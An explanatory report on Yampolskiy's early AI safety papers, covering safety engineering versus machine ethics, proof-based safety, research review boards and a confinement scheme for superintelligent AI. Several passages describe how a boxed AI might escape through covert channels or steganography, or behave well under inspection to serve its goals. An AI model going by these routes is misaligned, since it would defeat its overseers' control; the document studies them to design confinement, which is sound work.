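# Early academic papers on AI safety engineering and AI confinement, 2010–2014

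## The papers and the people who wrote them

In the early 2010s Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, wrote a few academic papers on how to keep very capable artificial intelligence from harming people. He argued that this was a job more for engineers than for moral philosophers, and that keeping a machine smarter than its makers in a closed environment was a computer security problem. Few academics worked on these problems then, and most of the writing came from outside universities, especially from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an advocacy and research group that had written about the dangers of AI since 2000 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yampolskiy's university credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011 (UofL News, *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence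 could harm humanity*, 2024). By that account his papers began an academic field, but they may have mostly brought the Institute's ideas into academic publications.

This report covers five papers. Yampolskiy proposed AI safety engineering as a new discipline in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), called "the 2011 engineering paper" here because it is the text of a 2011 talk. He reviewed other people's proposals in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012, "the Singularity Paradox paper") and worked out a scheme for confining an AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012, "the confinement paper"). He and Joshua Fox then expanded the 2011 engineering paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012, "the 2012 rewrite"). The last and longest paper is Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015, "the survey").

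### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The AI programs of 2010 were narrow, so one that played chess could not sort mail. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including tasks new to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the term, unlike "human-level AI", does not imply a human-like mind. A superintelligence far exceeds the human level in nearly every field. Yampolskiy and Fox follow the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. This definition does not require wisdom or goodwill, so a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue a goal that nobody would endorse.

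The step from AGI to superintelligence rests on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Many writers call this event the singularity, a word that appears in the Institute's name and in two of Yampolskiy's titles. The philosopher David Chalmers revived the argument for academic readers in *The Singularity* (2010). The argument is that if people build a machine somewhat better than themselves at designing machines, that machine can design one better than anything people could have designed, including itself, and the same reasoning applies to its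 successor.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI repeatedly designs better versions of itself. Yampolskiy and Fox write that an AI on ordinary computers could add hardware, and could improve its software by continuing the work of its human engineers. Following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, they also argue that an AI would have reason to seek greater intelligence whatever its makers wanted it for, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim.

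Good's argument is weak because it leaves open how large each improvement will be. Suppose that each generation improves on the last by half as much as the one before did. The improvement never stops, yet the total never exceeds twice the first gain. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink so fast, and in 2010 there was little evidence either way. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, objected that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and that resources always run out. In 2009 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Yampolskiy quoted both in the Singularity Paradox paper but still treated the explosion as a working assumption. He was vaguer about the timing, citing writers who expected human-level machines in anywhere from 20 to 200 years.

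### Who was writing about this around 2010

The Institute was a charity funded by donations. Its founder and main thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had taught himself the subject and published most of his work on the web, including *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004. Friendly AI was his name for AI whose goals favour humans and continue to do so as it improves itself. The Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference for a general audience, and many of its supporters argued on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The Institute had begun to reach academics too. Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York and said that the invitation had spurred him to think further about the singularity. In October 2010 Fox and Carl Shulman, who worked at the Institute, had a paper at a European conference on computing and philosophy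 in Munich. Yampolskiy viewed these efforts favourably from outside the Institute. In the 2011 engineering paper he suggested that advocacy by "organizations like SIAI" (the Institute's initials) might be one reason mainstream publications had started to touch on AI safety.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), unlike the Institute, was part of a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study large-scale questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction. AI was one of several topics. Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong worked there on the idea of an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. The FHI and the Institute were separate bodies with different funders, but they were on close terms. Bostrom co-edited the 2008 Oxford University Press volume in which Yudkowsky set out the case for AI risk, and the two wrote a handbook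 chapter on the ethics of AI together. Ideas that reached Yampolskiy through Oxford were therefore not necessarily independent of the Institute.

Machine ethics was a separate field, which Sotala and Yampolskiy describe as concerned with creating AI systems that make appropriate moral choices. It took shape around an AAAI symposium in 2005 and articles in journals such as *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, and in 2009 Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The literature was young. According to Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*, only about 100 of the book's roughly 450 sources dealt with the field's major questions. Researchers argued over which moral theory to give a machine (Kant's, the utilitarians', even Jewish ethics) and whether to program it as rules from the top down, train the machine on examples from the bottom up, or combine the two.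 Some proposed a "Moral Turing Test", which a machine would pass by answering moral questions as a person would. Most researchers were thinking of the robots of their own day or the near future. Yampolskiy and Fox complained that the field dealt with machines of roughly human intelligence or below and left out those far above it, which were the Institute's main concern.

### Yampolskiy before 2011, and his co-authors

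Yampolskiy's training was outside both circles. He finished a combined bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at the Rochester Institute of Technology in 2004, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, then went to the University at Buffalo for his doctorate. He held a four-year National Science Foundation fellowship as a doctoral student, according to his University of Louisville faculty page, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*. His first security papers came out in 2006 and dealt with detecting intruders on computer networks and how people choose passwords.

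His speciality became behavioral biometrics, which is recognising people by how they act instead of by their faces or fingerprints. A survey he wrote with Venu Govindaraju appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Biometrics* in 2008. Yampolskiy's own contribution was to identify players by their strategy in games. A poker player bets and folds in a characteristic way, and a program playing in a human's place has its own patterns. In 2007 he and Govindaraju published a method for detecting bots. He finished a doctorate on the security of online poker in 2008, and his book on game strategy as a biometric followed in 2009.

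In August 2008 he became an assistant professor at Louisville, where he turned from recognising people to recognising artificial agents. He called the new subject artimetrics, which meant identifying, classifying and authenticating bots, robots and virtual-reality avatars for security. He and Marina Gavrilova presented work on recognising avatars in Singapore in October 2010. In 2011 he and other co-authors tried face-recognition software on avatars and tested whether programs that identify a text's author could tell one chat bot from another. A 2010 paper dealt with steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking data. Steganography is directly relevant to confinement because a confined AI might try to smuggle information out in its answers.

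Yampolskiy and Fox trace the word "artimetrics" to a 2008 paper and explain that it builds on "artilect", the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's contraction of "artificial intellect". De Garis had used the term in *The Artilect War* (2005), a book that predicts a war over whether to build superintelligent machines. So Yampolskiy had some contact with the literature on superintelligence three years before he wrote about safety engineering, and through a writer outside the Institute, though we can't tell from one borrowed word how much of that literature he had read.

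In a 2024 interview with UofL News, Yampolskiy said that while writing algorithms to keep bots out of online casinos, he realised that the bots were "only going to get better". His publications confirm that he worked on bots, but the account of how that work led him to superintelligence rests on his memory. He gave it some sixteen years after his doctorate, when he was already well known for the subject. He also continued his earlier work alongside the new, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists several of his papers on avatar faces and chat bots for 2012, the year the confinement paper appeared.

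His two co-authors were affiliated with the Institute. Fox signed the 2012 rewrite as a research associate, and Sotala listed the Institute, by then called MIRI, as his affiliation on the survey. Both already had papers on superintelligence in the proceedings of the 2010 Munich conference.

### When each paper appeared

Two of the five papers began as contributions to the same conference, Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, which the philosopher Vincent Müller organised in Thessaloniki, Greece. They appear one after the other in the volume he edited for Springer.

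| Paper | Authors | Conference | Online | Print | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2011 engineering paper | Yampolskiy | 3–4 October 2011 | 23 August 2012 | 24 August 2012, copyright 2013 | *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Springer), pp. 389–396 |
| The Singularity Paradox paper | Yampolskiy | 3–4 October 2011 | 23 August 2012 | 24 August 2012, copyright 2013 | Same volume, pp. 397–413 |
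| The confinement paper | Yampolskiy | – | – | January 2012 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* 19 (1–2), pp. 194–214 |
| The 2012 rewrite | Yampolskiy and Fox | – | 24 August 2012 | 2013 | *Topoi* 32, pp. 217–226 |
| The survey | Sotala and Yampolskiy | – | 19 December 2014 | January 2015 | *Physica Scripta* 90, article 018001 |

Authors cite the 2011 engineering paper under 2011, 2012 or 2013, depending on whether they go by the talk, the release of the book or the copyright line. Springer's web page for Müller's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* puts the conference in October 2012, which cannot be right, because Springer released the eBook in August 2012. The organisers' site, PT-AI, gives the dates as 3 and 4 October 2011, and Müller (2011), in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, reported on the meeting two weeks later. He noted "a move towards respectability" for discussion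 of the singularity and named Yampolskiy, Bostrom and Sandberg among the speakers responsible.

The order of publication is also a poor guide to the order of writing. The confinement paper reached print first, but Yampolskiy already summarised its scheme in the 2011 engineering paper, so he probably worked on the two at about the same time. The 2012 rewrite came out on the same day as the hardcover containing the paper it expands. Yampolskiy and Fox list several web sources as consulted in January and February 2012, so at least part of the rewriting happened in the winter after the conference. Any change of argument between the two versions therefore took only months.

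The survey took the longest to publish. Sotala (2013) announced it as a technical report in July 2013, *Physica Scripta* received it in April 2014, and it went online that December. In a footnote, Sotala and Yampolskiy mention an important new work by Bostrom that appeared too late for them to take properly into account. Although the survey is dated 2015, it describes the field as it stood around 2013.

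### Five tests of separateness

The papers could be independent of the Institute in one sense and tied to it in another. For example, a professor at a state university can borrow all his ideas from an advocacy group, and a member of that group can publish in a physics journal whose editors have never heard of the group. The question of whether the papers were independent is therefore easier to answer as five separate questions.

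1. Where did the ideas come from? Yampolskiy had his security work to draw on, and also philosophers, science fiction and a decade of the Institute's web pages. What counts here is who published an idea first and whether Yampolskiy is likely to have seen it. People do sometimes arrive at the same thought independently.
2. Whom do the papers cite? Anyone can count the entries in a reference list, which makes this the most checkable of the tests. A count treats a citation made in order to disagree the same as one that acknowledges a debt, however, and authors do not cite everything they have read.
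3. Who employed and funded the authors? A salary from Louisville points one way, and a fellowship or a staff post at the Institute the other. The timing matters as much as the tie, because a post that Yampolskiy took up after writing a paper cannot have shaped it.
4. Who published the papers? Outside editors and reviewers are a check that the Institute did not control. But the Institute put out its own editions of some of these texts, and the people who ran the academic venues had connections too.
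5. Who used the papers later? If computer security researchers took up the confinement scheme, the papers had a life of their own. If nearly all the later readers came from the circle around the Institute and the FHI, the papers belonged to that circle in practice, whatever Yampolskiy intended.

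## The argument for safety engineering instead of machine ethics

In the 2011 engineering paper, Yampolskiy argues that trying to give machines morals is the wrong way to make them safe. He lists ten names that researchers had used for work on ethics and machines, from "roboethics" to "artificial morals", and complains that most of the publications are philosophy whose writers repeat that machines need ethics and then argue about whose ethics to use. He wants practising computer scientists to work on the problem under a new name, AI safety engineering. His title calls machine ethics "a wrong approach", but in the text he asks only that scientific work supplement the philosophy.

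He argues that ethical norms are not universal, so nobody could choose a code for machines "to the satisfaction of humanity as a whole". He adds that a machine that matched human moral behaviour would also match human failings, which designers should not accept. He concludes that machines should be "inherently safe and law abiding" and should never make a serious moral judgment about people.

### Choosing a code for everyone

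People disagree about ethics, but no law satisfies all of humanity either. Countries adopt laws without unanimity, and their laws differ. So the objection also applies to the law-abiding machine, because somebody has to choose which law it follows.

Yampolskiy supports his preference for law with a long quotation from a 2009 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argues that parties with different values can still share a law for settling disputes. If robots get what they want by trading, people need not care much what they want. This is a good reason to prefer law to ethics, because it requires less agreement. But Hanson's robots obey the law because they benefit from trade and need the law among themselves. For the later period, when robots are vastly more capable than people, he compares humans to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have little to offer and hope the locals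 will respect their property. He does not explain in the quoted passage why the locals would continue to respect it.

Machine ethicists responded by working in one domain at a time. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, helped to found the field. In their 2007 article *Machine Ethics*, which is in Yampolskiy's reference list, they claimed only that a machine could learn an ethical principle "at least in a limited domain". Their domain was medicine, and they describe their program in an interview with two Greek philosophers (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, in *Towards Moral Machines*). In each case, a patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program represents each case by scores from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: to respect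 the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The Andersons gave it several cases in which the right answer was clear, and it used inductive logic to find a rule that fitted them. Under this rule, the health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

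The Andersons' method requires medical ethicists to agree about particular cases, not on a universal ethics. Where the ethics is in dispute, the Andersons would rather keep a human in charge. The method therefore works only where ethicists agree, and a system that considers three duties and two possible actions is far from AGI. The first step of Yampolskiy's argument is a fair objection to giving machines a general moral code, but not to giving a machine a narrow one.

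### Human behaviour as the standard

The second step of the argument concerns the Moral Turing Test, which uses a person's answers as its standard. Yampolskiy objects that acting like a human includes acting immorally at times. He cites a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser for this point, so machine ethicists had already noticed the problem.

The objection works against anyone whose goal is ordinary human conduct, but that is not Susan Leigh Anderson's goal. She told her interviewers, "We are not ideal beings!" and added that designers can do better than to model human behaviour. One test from the Andersons' work compares a program's choices with those of an ethicist instead of an average person, though the program could still copy the ethicist's mistakes.

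A much later experiment bears on whether a machine that learns from people must share their faults. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or the language model GPT-4 had written them. They rated the model's evaluations higher than the human ones on almost every measure, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. This is weak evidence about conduct, because a system can write well about morality and act badly. But it does count against the idea that a machine that copies people can do no better than the average person.

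### Whether safety is enough

Yampolskiy writes that nobody needs machines that are "Full Ethical Agents", a term from a 2006 article by the philosopher James Moor. Moor explained his four categories to general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad effects. Implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or an aircraft system that warns the pilot that the ground is near, have ethical considerations built into their design. Explicit ethical agents can apply ethical principles to a situation and resolve conflicts between them. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do.

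Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought that full agents were too ambitious, at least for the time being, and that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". So Yampolskiy was attacking a goal that Moor had advised against. Yampolskiy's inherently safe machine would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme, and their real disagreement is over whether built-in safety is enough.

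The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins made a similar objection in 2018. They argued that if the purpose of a moral machine is to prevent harm, then the real subject is safety and talk of morality adds nothing. Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied separately in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Adam Poulsen accepted that safe design comes first. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, to preserve the user's independence, but takes back control when a collision is near. Ben Byford, a technologist, worried that a machine with only safety features would do nothing in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The roboticist Alan Winfield was closer to Yampolskiy's position. He called implicitly ethical machines "a good thing" and doubted that it was wise to use explicitly ethical ones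 outside the laboratory.

The Andersons gave the best example. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push the child over to stop him running in front of a car. A rule against ever pushing a child would be simple and easy to check, but if the robot followed it here, the child would be killed. An engineer can add an exception for cases where pushing prevents a worse injury, but the engineer has then made a moral decision in advance for the machine about how to weigh one harm against another. The disagreement about ethics in Yampolskiy's first step therefore comes back when someone has to define "safe".

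Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, identified where the two camps disagree. He wrote that robots at the time worked in limited domains, so their designers could build in all the ethics they needed. A machine that could learn about any domain and move freely in the world would meet situations nobody had listed, and it would need moral reasoning of its own. Yampolskiy would agree that built-in rules would not be enough for such a machine, but he concludes that nobody should build one. Erica Neely, a philosopher in the same group, thought it was too late to stop.

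Yampolskiy explained the distinction again in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute. He said machine ethics aims to build "an artificial ethicist", whereas safety engineering means treating an AI like any other product and checking whether it strictly follows its formal specification. He contrasted a fully autonomous military drone, which has to decide which people are enemies who deserve to die, with a drone under human control, which finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide. He admitted that real cases were less clear-cut. He argued for keeping a person in charge of such decisions because he thought people who gave up moral oversight could never get it back and could not punish the machine for its mistakes.

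The drone example does not separate the camps as neatly as Yampolskiy hoped, because the Andersons also held for years that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. By 2021 Susan Leigh Anderson had made an exception for driverless cars, which she expected to kill fewer people than human drivers do. She thought this was consistent with their old position because people would write the rules and answer for the results. Yampolskiy later co-wrote *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) with philosophers and engineers of machine ethics, including Winfield. The paper describes two ways to get ethical behaviour from a machine. People can give it moral agency, or they can identify the unethical options and make them unavailable to it. The second is close to what Yampolskiy had proposed in 2011 as the alternative to machine ethics. The paper had nine authors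 and may not express his view exactly, but he had evidently stopped treating the two approaches as rivals.

### The grand challenge

Yampolskiy's most original demand in 2011 was for safety mechanisms that still work "after thousands of generations" of recursive self-improvement without human interference. Ideally, each generation would also produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check.

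The request for proofs is clever because checking a mathematical proof takes much less ability than finding it. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before, so people could, in principle, verify the safety of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. But a proof establishes only the statement it proves, so someone must first define safe behaviour in formal terms. Yampolskiy offers no such definition, and the child and the car show how hard it would be to write one.

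Small error rates also add up over thousands of generations. If each generation's proof independently has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a fatal flaw, the probability that at least one proof misses a flaw over a thousand generations is about 63 percent. Keeping that probability below 1 percent would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per generation.

The two halves of the request are also in tension. If outsiders check every generation, people are involved thousands of times, and the machines can improve no faster than people can check them. If nobody does, each machine has to approve its own successor. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that requires proof can therefore approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, but generally not one that reasons in an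 equally strong system. In 2014 the Institute, by then called MIRI, reported that toy models of self-modifying AI ran into this "Löbian obstacle", and listed overcoming it among its research problems. So the challenge was serious, and the Institute's researchers were working on a version of it in mathematical detail that Yampolskiy's paper lacks.

He has doubts about it himself. Some people argue, he writes, that the challenge has no solution, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. Errors in a design multiply as it grows more complex, "perhaps even exponentially", and a single bug in a self-improving system "will violate all safety guarantees". Even a perfect design could go wrong later through faulty hardware or a short circuit. He cites no source for the claim that errors multiply, and he does not answer these doubts before moving on.

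The claim about a single bug is too strong as it stands. MIRI's researchers wrote that it might be acceptable for an AI to introduce occasional errors into its own speech synthesis, but not into the module that approves changes to itself. If engineers can keep those parts separate, most bugs will leave the guarantee intact, but a bug in the approval module could break it because that module approves every later design.

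By 2013 Yampolskiy had given up on the challenge. He told Muehlhauser that such a proof was impossible because there are limits to what anyone can verify, that the best possible outcome was a "probabilistically safe system", and that fully autonomous machines could never be safe. Muehlhauser had suggested that safety engineering might be enough for limited AIs, but that autonomous AIs with general intelligence would have to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed about the limits of safety engineering but rejected the alternative, because human values are inconsistent and keep changing. He also thought a very intelligent machine would see built-in friendliness to humans as a bias and reason its way out of it, as some people do with the religion of their childhood. Muehlhauser replied that what counts as rational depends on an agent's goals, so a machine that valued human flourishing for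 its own sake would have no reason to give up that value. If Yampolskiy were right, his argument would apply equally to built-in respect for the law.

### Compared with aviation and nuclear power

The 2011 engineering paper is eight pages long, including more than two pages of references. Its technical content is the grand challenge and a summary of Yampolskiy's confinement scheme, in which people ask a sealed AI only safe questions. He mentions that some concrete work on safe adaptive software had begun but does not describe it. The paper contains no hazard analysis, failure rates or experiments. He had complained that machine ethics was mostly philosophy, but so was his own paper, and the Andersons, who worked on machine ethics, had built a working program.

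Safety engineers in established industries begin by listing what can go wrong. In nuclear power, they trace chains of failures, such as a pump that stops and a backup that does not start, and assign each link a probability to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they reject designs in which any single failure could cause it. Engineers assume that parts will break and arrange them so that no single failure is catastrophic. They would consider a system in which one bug cancels every guarantee badly designed, whereas Yampolskiy treats that fragility as a fact about complex systems.

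In Yampolskiy's defence, there was no AGI to measure in 2011, and software does not fail the way pumps do. A second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first, so backups help less. Tests are also less informative for autonomous systems. MIRI quoted a 2012 paper on Air Force flight-critical systems, according to which it was becoming impossible to test every state of such a system. Safety therefore comes down to a judgment that, after a certain amount of testing, "the system appears to be safe". An intelligent machine might also behave well under inspection because that serves its goals, and a failure rate from tests would then mean little. For these reasons nobody could have copied the aviation method directly. But Yampolskiy could still have done the first part, since listing the ways a sealed AI might get out requires no working AI.

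### AGI research as unethical research

Yampolskiy cannot guarantee that an AGI would be safe, so he argues for restricting AGI research. He writes that teaching a computer to sort mail or check spelling is ethical but research toward AGI is not, and he compares such research with human cloning, some experiments on great apes, and chemical and nuclear weapons. First, a true AGI could outcompete people at everything, making humankind "unnecessary and so subject to extinction". Second, it might be conscious in the way that people are, so experiments on it could make it suffer.

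The first reason doesn't explain why being unnecessary would lead to people's extinction. Retired people are unnecessary to the economy and go on living. For extinction to follow, the machines would need goals that people stand in the way of, or people would have to lose the means to live, and Yampolskiy shows neither. He does describe a more gradual danger, quoting at length from the 1995 manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs. In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". This requires neither hostile machines nor an intelligence explosion. It is a better argument than the one about extinction, but it also applies to narrow systems, which Yampolskiy says pose no such risk.

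He proposes review boards like those that examine medical research. A team of AI experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned a limited system or might lead to AGI. Research that might lead to AGI could lose its funding or be partially or completely banned, possibly with an exception for work on safety and control.

Medical boards can do their job because they know whom they are protecting and can see what the experiment will do to them. An AI board would have to predict where a line of research might lead, and Yampolskiy offers no test for telling a step toward AGI from an ordinary improvement in a field such as machine learning. The exception for safety work would also be hard to police, because testing a control mechanism for AGI requires something like an AGI. American medical boards must include a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, whereas Yampolskiy's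 board would consist of AI experts, who have a professional interest in the research going ahead.

The biggest difficulty is that a board that works through funding has power over university researchers but little over a private company or an individual. In 2013 Yampolskiy told Muehlhauser that he would not be surprised if the first AI "came out of a garage" and that not much could be done to prevent it. He also thought that forcing the necessary restrictions on the whole world was neither practical nor desirable.

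Other philosophers later proposed committees to oversee AI research, but for a different purpose. At a conference on the ethics of AI hosted by NYU (2016), John Basl and Ronald Sandler presented "The Case for AI Research Subjects Oversight Committees" in a session on the moral status of AI systems. As the title suggests, these committees would protect the AI itself as a research subject. Protecting the AI was Yampolskiy's second reason, and he might have reached it by the same analogy with medicine that they did.

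### No rights for robots

Yampolskiy rejects all rights for machines, which he says should be "inferior by design" and "expendable as needed". He argues that machines cannot feel pain, or at least that people can design them not to feel anything. He also argues that robots with rights would eventually get the vote and, since anyone can copy software, would soon outnumber human voters.

The second argument is sound for voting rights, since a single programmer could otherwise create enough voters to form a majority. But the law can grant other rights without the right to vote. Companies can own property and go to court, and the law protects animals from cruelty, though neither can vote. The law could likewise forbid tormenting a conscious machine without giving it a vote.

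The first argument conflicts with the previous page, where he gave the possible suffering of an AGI as a reason not to do the research. That reason disappears if designers can be sure of building a machine that feels nothing, but if they cannot be sure, he has no grounds for calling every machine expendable. He could resolve this by saying that researchers must avoid creating conscious machines until they understand consciousness, but he does not.

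Some machine ethicists were nearly as strict about rights as he was. Moor thought that robots short of full ethical agency would have no rights, so people could repair or reprogram them when they misbehaved. But Susan Leigh Anderson, in Anderson and colleagues, said that people should treat a machine that resembles a human or an animal as if it had moral standing, even though nobody may ever know whether it is sentient. She borrowed the reasoning from Kant, who held that people who are cruel to animals find it easier to be cruel to one another.

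Yampolskiy's refusal also weakens his case for law-abiding machines. Hanson's robots keep the peace because they are partners who trade by agreement and settle disputes under a law that both sides accept. A machine that its owner may destroy at will has nothing to trade and no dispute that a court would hear, so it has none of Hanson's reasons to obey the law.

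## Confinement as a computer security problem

If a machine has no reason of its own to obey people, its makers need another way to control it. Several writers before Yampolskiy had suggested confining a dangerous AI. His scheme drew on computer security, where researchers had spent almost forty years working on how to confine untrustworthy programs.

### Confining ordinary programs

In the early 1970s many people shared a single large computer, and a user might run somebody else's program on private data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a three-page paper from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Butler Lampson (1973) called the user the customer and the program the service. A customer who gets wrong results at least has evidence of the fault, but a service that passes the customer's data to its owner usually leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement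 problem". A solution may stop some programs from working, as long as no confined program can leak data.

Lampson sorted the leaks by the channel they use. A program can write to storage that someone else later reads. It can use a legitimate channel, which exists to carry information out, such as the bill that the owner needs to see. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the computer's load.

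Cutting the program off from everything would close all of these, but Lampson thought total isolation "quite impractical". He instead required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, and that the customer decide in advance what the program puts into any legitimate or covert channel. For billing, the owner would publish a price list and the customer would calculate the bill, so the owner could learn from it only what the customer had put there. Controlling the covert channels might require slowing the program down, and a customer who could tolerate some leakage might accept a limit on how much information the channels can carry. Lampson also conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

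Only part of this applies to AI. Lampson's customer wants to keep a secret from the service's owner, whereas people who confine an AI worry about what its output will lead them to do. The customer can also fix the bill in advance because the bill is not what the customer is buying, but people who could fix an AI's answer in advance would have no reason to ask the question. For the answer itself, that leaves Lampson's less demanding alternative of limiting how much information the channel can carry.

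### Boxes, oracles and the leakproof singularity

Yampolskiy traces the idea of confining a superintelligence to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler suggested confining machines with superhuman abilities so that people could study their outputs and use them safely.

Bostrom contributed the idea of an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, and LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits him with the name. In the 2011 engineering paper, Yampolskiy cites Bostrom for the idea but gives the web address of a 2008 LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, the Institute's founder, so he seems to have learned of it through Yudkowsky. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its full academic treatment in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They analysed several methods of controlling an oracle, including physical confinement and restrictions on what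 people may ask, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Their acknowledgments include Yudkowsky and his colleagues Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman.

An oracle and a box are different safeguards, though writers often pair them. A box limits what a machine can reach, regardless of its goals. The term "oracle" describes the job a machine's makers gave it, and the machine will keep to that job only if they designed it well or confined it.

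In *The Singularity*, Chalmers divides safeguards into internal constraints, which concern how the AI works and what it values, and external constraints, which concern its relation to people. A machine that answers questions and has no goals of its own falls under internal constraints. He discusses this option only briefly because he expects somebody to build autonomous AI eventually anyway.

His external constraint is to create AI inside a virtual world, where it can act freely without affecting ours. People would watch it there in many settings to find out whether it was benign. In the ideal case, which he calls the leakproof singularity, nothing could leak out of the virtual world, even if the AIs inside it designed better AIs for many generations.

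Chalmers then argues that his ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets some information leave its world and affect ours. He adds that people would have to stop information from getting in, which rules out talking with the AI or giving it any data about human beings. The simulated world should also contain as few clues as possible that somebody designed it.

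Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for early systems, because they are almost certainly safer than giving the systems physical bodies. If observers dislike what they see, they can leave the AI in isolation or slow down the simulation's clock. He thinks switching it off may not be an option, because this would be "a form of genocide" if the AI is conscious. If observers like what they see, they can allow limited communication and later connect the AI to the physical world. They might have to decide when the systems begin to design others as intelligent as themselves. A simulation also ties the AI's speed to that of the computer running it, which Chalmers considers a possible advantage because it would hold back an intelligence explosion.

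Chalmers uses the box as a test that an AI can pass. Yampolskiy presents *Leakproofing the Singularity* as an attempt to formalise and address Chalmers's problem, but he thinks nobody should ever let an AI out. He therefore needed a way to get some use out of a permanently confined AI.

### Yampolskiy's definition

Roman Yampolskiy defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without permission from a "confinement authority". An AI that gets past this restriction has escaped.

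The definition takes its two kinds of channel from Lampson. It is wider than his because the word "exchange" covers information going in as well as coming out, as Chalmers had recommended. It is also strict, since a single unauthorised message counts as an escape even if the AI stays where it is.

In another respect the definition is too loose. It makes escape depend on authorisation, so an AI has not escaped if the confinement authority decides to open the box, however bad the authority's reasons. The definition leaves out the judgment of the people in charge, which is the subject of the best-known objections to confinement.

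In the confinement paper, Yampolskiy also proposed that only unintelligent programs with no option to release the AI should supervise and maintain it. He wanted the AI's important modules to run under homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so that the AI could use these modules but not analyse them. Craig Gentry had published the first complete scheme of this kind only in 2009, and early versions were many thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, so in 2012 this was a suggestion for the future.

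Yampolskiy believed that his protocol would be secure against leaks even if the AI had a full description of it. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a good cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same standard is right for confining an AI, which may be better than its keepers at working out how its confinement works.

### Safe questions

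The scheme centres on restricting what people may ask the AI. In the 2011 engineering paper, Yampolskiy defines a safe question as one a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. In the confinement paper, he further limits the AI to questions with two equally likely answers.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. The scientist could develop and test either without the AI, but each would take about three years, and they seem equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy gives three reasons why this is safe. The two answers are equally likely to be correct. A person could settle the question alone, so the AI's help "will only speedup progress but in no way change the outcome". And the answer fits into a single bit, so the AI can hardly hide a message in it.

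How far the second reason holds depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that exactly one of the cures works and that the scientist can test only one at a time. A scientist who guesses is equally likely to need three years or six, so the average wait is 4.5 years. If the scientist starts with the cure the AI names, and the AI is right with probability p, the average wait is 6 − 3p years. That is 3.3 years if the AI is right nine times out of ten, and 5.4 years if it is right one time in five. Following the AI shortens the average wait only if p is greater than one half.

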